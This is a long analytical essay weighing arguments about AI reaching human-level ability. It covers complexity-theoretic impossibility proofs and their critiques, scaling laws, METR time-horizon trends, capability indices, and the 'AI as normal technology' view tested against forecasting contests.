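In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), a fictional engineer called Dr. Ingenia tries to use machine learning to build a human-like AI. She can collect as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours people might display in them. The examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a program that would meet her goal exists. The program only has to fit in her available memory.

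Suppose that n binary digits are enough to describe a situation s. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might display in s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when s comes from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. This margin can be tiny, but it can't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. For example, if people might display 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the margin is one in 10,000, so A passes if it succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time she tries. A small chance of finding one is enough.

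Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than n^c, for some constant c. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second, and compare an algorithm that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ:

| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
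| 50 | About 0.1 thousandths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of n binary digits, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more digits in the same time. A hundred binary digits is a small input, enough to store about a dozen letters of text. An intractable problem need not take exactly 2ⁿ steps, but the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n.

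The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would provide a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get samples of strings of n binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size predicts them with probability greater than

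1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term quickly becomes negligible as n grows. You have to work out which of the two is true. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as the behaviour. You would then test the resulting program on new samples, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find one that clearly beats chance, and if no program beats chance, it can't. So you could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

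They conclude from this that AGI is not bound to arrive soon, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to approximate human behaviour. They say the same of systems meant to match a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning. They think chatbots seem human-like because people don't test them rigorously enough.

### Whether human behaviour is the hard case

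In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the argument, which uses D in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The reduction needs the broader definition because it gives the learning method data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could work very well on human data and fail on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance.

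Human data have a lot of structure. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. A cryptographic hash function is at the other extreme, scrambling its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples. The proof shows that some distributions can't be learned in a reasonable time, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

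Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than average grey.

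The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design suited photographs. Every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it finds some patterns more easily than others, and no bias is best for all possible data. A proof that human-like AI is computationally intractable would therefore have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. It would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

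Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. People can follow many kinds of algorithms, and some might scramble their inputs the way a hash function does. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. The calculation may be easy to learn from data that include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be impossible but uninteresting, like guessing a message in a secret code without the key. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned, not that he has shown it can be.

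This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because they gave her ideal conditions. The clean data do make her job easier than a real engineer's, but her method has to work on every distribution rather than only the one a real engineer faces.

Guerzhoy's critique came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In later work, van Rooij and Guest repeat that AI systems are decoys and "cannot scale". A 2024 Neerlandistiek report on one of van Rooij's talks gives a narrower version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification is sensible, but it concerns the models,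 while Guerzhoy objects to the lack of assumptions about the data.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Results about intractability usually concern the worst case. A problem counts as intractable if every algorithm is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of places, is intractable in this sense unless a widely held conjecture is false. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest possible. Finding a route that is good but not necessarily the shortest is far easier.

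Guerzhoy gives another example, the satisfiability problem, which asks whether you can set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. No known method solves every case quickly. But a fast method exists when each condition involves at most two variables, so the difficulty of the general problem doesn't show that a particular list is hard.

For this reason *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, maintains that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or of people. This goes too far, because some problems, including those that modern cryptography depends on, are hard in typical cases too. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two large, randomly chosen primes, and a cleverer AI may not find one either. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI has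 brought most of the benefits people would expect if every problem with easily checked answers were easy to solve, while leaving encryption unbroken. AI systems seem to do well on problems with structure they can exploit, which good encryption is designed to lack.

The difference between worst and typical cases also matters for the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that any AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations. If 100 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 10^30 possible situations, so a program could be wrong in about 10^28 of them and still be right in 99 per cent. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that AI systems can't do appreciably better than chance, but a chatbot that answers a paragraph of English with a relevant paragraph of English does far better than one that picks letters at random.

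A theorem that limited AI in practice would have to describe the situations that arise in some task and show that most of them are hard at the sizes that matter. It would also have to allow for mistakes, since people rarely need a system to be perfect, and for systems that can run other programs or look things up. Cryptographers have something close to this for code-breaking, though their results depend on unproven assumptions, and nobody has anything like it for diagnosing patients or writing software.

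### Whether the limit would apply to people

People are even worse than computers at breaking codes, so the difficulty of breaking them is no evidence that machines will fall short of us. A proof that learning human behaviour from examples is intractable has the same weakness as the argument from distribution shift. If such learning were intractable for every learner, no child could do it. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that children are born with the right biases, which is plausible, but engineers might find suitable biases too.

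Guerzhoy similarly argues from evolution that if no physical process can feasibly produce something that uses language as people do, then our existence is either an astronomically unlikely accident or evidence against the conjecture these proofs rely on, that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. Evolution had billions of years, far fewer than the 40 trillion in the table. One reply is that evolution didn't learn from a collection of human behaviour, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But developers don't have to rely only on such a collection either, because they can use reinforcement learning.

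Van Rooij has applied arguments about intractability to human thinking for years. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes a paper in which she, Patricia Rich and others argue that working out the mental processes behind behaviour is hard even for scientists with perfect data. She also holds that human thinking must be tractable, because people manage to do it. Van Rooij and Wright argue that psychologists should revise a theory's account of which problem people are solving if it implies that they routinely solve an intractable one, and that saying people use shortcuts doesn't help. By the same reasoning, a formal definition needs revising if it implies that machines can't learn to classify photographs, because they can.

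## The argument from trends in measured ability

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove that no machine could feasibly learn to behave like a person. Many AI researchers prefer to measure what machines have learned so far and project the trend forward. They argue that ability has risen smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, that machines have repeatedly overcome supposed barriers, and that nothing known in physics or computation limits machines to human-level ability.

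### Scaling laws and the bitter lesson

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models get better at predicting text in a very regular way as developers make them larger and train them on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more accurate formula in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable settings in the model (its parameters), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, so by the formula its loss is

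1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training Chinchilla took about as much computing power as training Gopher, and it also did better on most benchmarks.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what a writer will put next. The formula has no term for human performance. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do.

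The returns diminish, though, since ten times as much text only roughly halves the last term. Loss is also not the same as ability. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but nobody has a formula like this for abilities in general. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover.

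In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could use more computing power did better in the long run. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, for example, relied on massive search rather than a human-like understanding of the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, AI systems could recognise faces or judge what is relevant even though nobody can write down how people do it.

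In a reply the same month, Rodney Brooks argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different part of the work. For instance, people designed vision networks to recognise an object wherever it is in the picture, rather than leaving the networks to learn this. That is a fair correction to Sutton's history, but it gives no reason to expect machines to stop improving, since people can keep contributing ideas.

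### Physical limits and fallen barriers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that brains are far from the physical limits on thinking machines. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor performs about two billion cycles a second. Nerves carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while computers can send them optically at the speed of light, which is more than two million times faster. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

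These figures show that the human level is not a physical maximum, but they do not show that engineers will find a program good enough to use the extra speed. Brains are also more energy-efficient, running on about 20 watts. Still, given Bostrom's comparison, anyone who expects progress to stop at the human level needs to explain why. One possible reason is that machines learn from human data, but AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without any.

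The record of failed predictions also counts against claims to have found a barrier. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that a decade earlier it was easy to name things that most people could do and machines could not, such as identifying an object in a picture, transcribing speech or resolving a simple ambiguity. Machines now do all of these well, and he finds it hard to name any other such task that is likely to remain beyond them.

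This record of failed predictions is good evidence that people are bad at picking tasks that machines will never do. It is weaker evidence that there are no such tasks, because it leaves out the tasks that machines still cannot do. For example, no robot can yet do everything a plumber does.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

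METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. One way to write the fitted curve is

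P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and b measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR hires know little about each task beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

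Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the values below, in rounded form.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

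The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals. They are so wide because the newest models solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limits of these models' ability. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Earlier values seem more robust. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new values mostly fell within the old intervals.

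In November METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results as evidence about AI's ability to do AI research. According to figures that *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to The Information, a news site, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend. Going from 16 hours to 40 in the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and Astra would mean a doubling about every four months.

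### From 16 hours to a working month

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every T months, it will reach a working month after

T × log₂(167/h) months

Increasing the length of software tasks that AI can complete from 16 hours to about 170 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if each takes four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and at that rate the increase would take 24 months.

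| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a 4-month doubling | Months at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 4.3 | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 55 hours (top of the interval) | 1.6 | 6 | 11 |
| 40 hours (reported for Astra) | 2.1 | 8 | 14 |

The first three rows count from spring 2026 and the last from September. Because of the uncertainty in METR's measurement and in the doubling time, the estimated date ranges from the end of 2026 to late 2028. That uncertainty matters for planning next year's budget, but much less for judging whether machines will ever reach the mark. Reaching it would mean that a system completes about half of the month-long tasks in a set like METR's, not that it could do a month of a professional's job.

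### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't show a long trend. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain, a bad model and a terrible one both score zero, and a good model and a superb one both score 100 per cent. Models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is about

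1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The calculation finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then go on one scale, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about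 every four months, which agrees with METR's recent trend.

Both measures rely on tasks that a computer can mark, which makes their agreement less impressive. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up and found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models on such tasks, partly because automatic marking makes reinforcement learning easy. The points on the index are also not a natural unit like hours. Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability only if the formula is right, so a steady rise doesn't prove that models are becoming more useful at a steady rate.

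### Whether the curve will bend

Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as bacteria in a dish, later level off in an S-shaped curve. If the horizon follows one with a ceiling of K hours, it grows at the rate

r(1 − h/K)

where r is the rate it would have with no ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 160 hours. At a horizon of 16 hours, growth would have slowed by only 10 per cent, which would turn a four-month doubling into one of about four months and two weeks. Nobody could see this in data as noisy as METR's. A ceiling just below a working month is therefore compatible with everything in the table of horizons.

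METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't rule one out. The objection that the trend could level off would have been just as good when the time horizon was four minutes, though, and it would have misled anyone who relied on it. It shows that the trend might end, but not that it will end at or below the human level.

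Progress may also consist of several S-curves, with a new method taking over as the old one levels off. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* gives an example. In November 2024, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that simply making models bigger was no longer bringing proportional gains, and many journalists wrote that AI had hit a wall. In December, OpenAI announced o3, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It beat earlier records on several difficult tests by a wide margin. This kind of progress can continue only as long as researchers keep finding new methods.

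A firmer reason to expect slowing is that the inputs can't keep growing this fast. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $59 trillion in ten years, roughly half of what the world now produces in a year. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Spending on reinforcement learning may also grow more slowly. Developers could increase it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is the largest part, it can grow only as fast as the total budget.

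Better algorithms can partly make up for this by getting more from the same computing power, and models can learn from problems with checkable answers as well as from human text. These limits are also practical ones that depend on money, electricity and chips rather than on what a machine could do, so they could delay human-level AI by decades without making it impossible.

The trend also does not show what caused the gains. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement about Mythos Preview, Marcus suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, rather than from larger language models. That would weaken the case for building ever larger models. But a system that finishes a task with a code interpreter has still finished it, so the objection challenges one explanation of the trend more than the trend itself.

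Another possible mechanism is that AI systems now help to build their successors. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, studying its internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), on Anthropic's own index. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from using AI in research, and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but the researchers didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

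Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look bigger. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

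### What a 50 per cent success rate leaves out

Marcus also objects that 50 per cent is a low bar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Fitting METR's curve to both numbers gives b ≈ 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about two minutes at 95 per cent and seven seconds at 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

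METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, agents would still become highly reliable, but later. A horizon that doubles every four months would take 11 doublings, or nearly four years, to grow from seven seconds to five hours. The delay matters less where work is easy to check, since someone can run an agent again if its program fails a test. It matters a great deal for a task such as moving money, where one mistake can be costly.

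The failures aren't spread evenly, either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. So the average partly reflects which tasks METR included, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that those tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. If these people all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because systems might improve faster at them than at real work.

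Naam calculates from AI companies' internal data that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of this 80 per cent horizon are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those estimates implied.

The results are different at a 50 per cent success rate. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting METR's curve to these numbers puts the 50 per cent horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two data points for each month, and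 researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But it suggests that agents' performance on real work is far behind their performance on benchmarks and is improving nearly as fast, at least at that success rate.

Progress also varies by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer by screen and mouse. METR found similar exponential trends but at very different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

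### Fast and slow forecasts

The fastest forecasts assume that the trend will speed up because AI will do more and more of the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wrote in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". According to the article, even most people who fear such an outcome expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

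A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the assumption. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

for infinitely many doublings. Nothing physical can do that, so the speed-up would have to end at some point, and the forecast depends on how far it gets first. METR found that data up to March 2025 fitted a plain exponential much better than a curve of this runaway type, but that was before the acceleration at Anthropic.

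Forecasters who extrapolated the trend have recently underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January prediction that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. If the reported figure for Astra is right, the horizon reached the top of her range by September.

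Slower forecasts often come from asking about everything people do, not just software. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Together, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Answers this sensitive to wording are weak evidence for any particular year.

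Someone can accept Naam's figures and still expect rapid change. The length of tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success would have to double about 9.3 times to go from 16 minutes to a working month. That would take about three years if each doubling took four months, five and a half years at seven months, and nine years at one year. A forecaster who puts month-long research tasks in the 2040s has to assume that progress will slow a great deal.

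Some abilities don't yet show a trend that can be extrapolated. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A string of failures can end suddenly, as it did in computer vision in 2012, or continue for decades, and researchers can't tell which from a fitted curve until models begin to succeed.

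## The argument that AI is limited by the world and matched by people who use it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (the critic of Moravec's paradox) and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly and stay under human control, even though they accept that its capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, although both transformed society. They don't think greater capability will put machines ahead of people, because people will be using the machines and because some events are too random for anyone to predict much better than experts already do.

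### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is how much power AI has, not how intelligent it is. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, we are already "superintelligent". On this view, AI is another tool, so better AI makes people more capable too.

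Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of losing control of AI into two steps, in which more capable systems first gain more power and then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step and try to ensure that powerful systems have safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, for example by monitoring them and restricting their access.

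The world also limits how fast AI can have effects. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan later added that medical trials often take 10 to 15 years. These obstacles affect when AI's benefits arrive more than what AI can eventually do, so they aren't inherent limits. Better systems might get around some of them. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a system that chose better candidates could lead to more medicines even if each trial took as long.

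### Errors that no predictor can avoid

Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument does concern an inherent limit. They argue that when outcomes are partly random, even the best possible predictor will sometimes be wrong, and they call this "irreducible error".

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best anyone can do is predict heads on every toss, which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Forecasters usually give probabilities instead, and a common way to mark them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If X is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, q is the true chance of heads and p is the forecast, the average score is

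E[(p − X)²] = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Lower scores are better. The first term is the irreducible error, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Someone who says 50 per cent every time averages 0.25, someone who says 60 per cent averages 0.22, and a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. No machine, however intelligent, can therefore beat the person who says 60 per cent by more than 0.01 on average. Even a perfect machine would need about 340 tosses for its average lead to reach twice the standard error, so the worse forecaster could easily win a short contest.

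But how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can know. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tossed a coin so precisely that it always landed the same way up. Anyone who knew the settings could predict every toss. For an election, nobody knows how much of the error comes from chance and how much from information that forecasters missed or misread. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people are already close to the limit in forecasting, but they don't measure how close.

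In a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that no superintelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are "pretty much already at those limits". But a firm limit at one range can leave plenty of room for improvement at another. Weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead, but forecasters have spent decades improving them at three, five and seven days.

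### Forecasting elections and wars

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when they have simple automated tools. The second is the same claim about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

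When they wrote, people were clearly ahead at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran four quarterly contests between its professional forecasters and AI systems from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals led in all four, and in three the lead was too large to attribute to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated its professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

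The gap closed faster on another test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas the benchmark's other questions are about data series such as share prices.

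On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

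Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast* (2026). It has a commercial interest in the matter, but its objections bear directly on what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted:

- **The human forecasts were old.** They came from a single exercise in 2024, and the institute used statistics to extend the comparison to later questions. The institute itself acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time.
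- **The forecasters worked largely alone.** They also updated their forecasts very little. Good Judgment's research found that teams consistently do better than individuals, and the prediction was particularly about teams.
- **Many questions weren't geopolitical.** One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.
- **Systems may copy the market.** An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

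In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench did better than those prices. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

The Metaculus Cup doesn't settle the matter either, because its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world and its questions covered only four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches. So the first prediction has not failed on its stated terms. It would fail if AI clearly beat a team of trained forecasters who were discussing and updating their forecasts on geopolitical questions. The institute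 planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but these will help only if it lets the forecasters work in their usual way.

We would also expect AI and people to be equally accurate for a while whichever side is right. If people are near the limit, AI will stop at about their level or slightly above it, and if they aren't, AI is passing through that level on its way up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives the second possibility about a 70 per cent chance. Daniel Reeves, who favours the first, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sport and 6 per cent on film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their games unpredictable, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. In sport, good forecasters' Brier scores were only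 0.04 better than the score for always saying 50 per cent, which makes the games about as unpredictable as the biased coin. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the professionals beat that score by 0.13.

Alexander then guesses how much room for improvement is left, using comparisons such as how far chess programs have pulled ahead of champions. If a market gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the event later happened, his best possible forecaster would on average have given it a chance of between 54 and 62 per cent. He calls these rough guesses, but they suggest that both sides could be partly right. AI might become clearly better than any person at forecasting and still be unable to foresee most surprises.

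AI's forecasting success so far has been on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that earlier systems did much worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often need answers to such questions. However, a forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if AI never becomes more accurate than people, it can forecast thousands of things that nobody would pay people to forecast.

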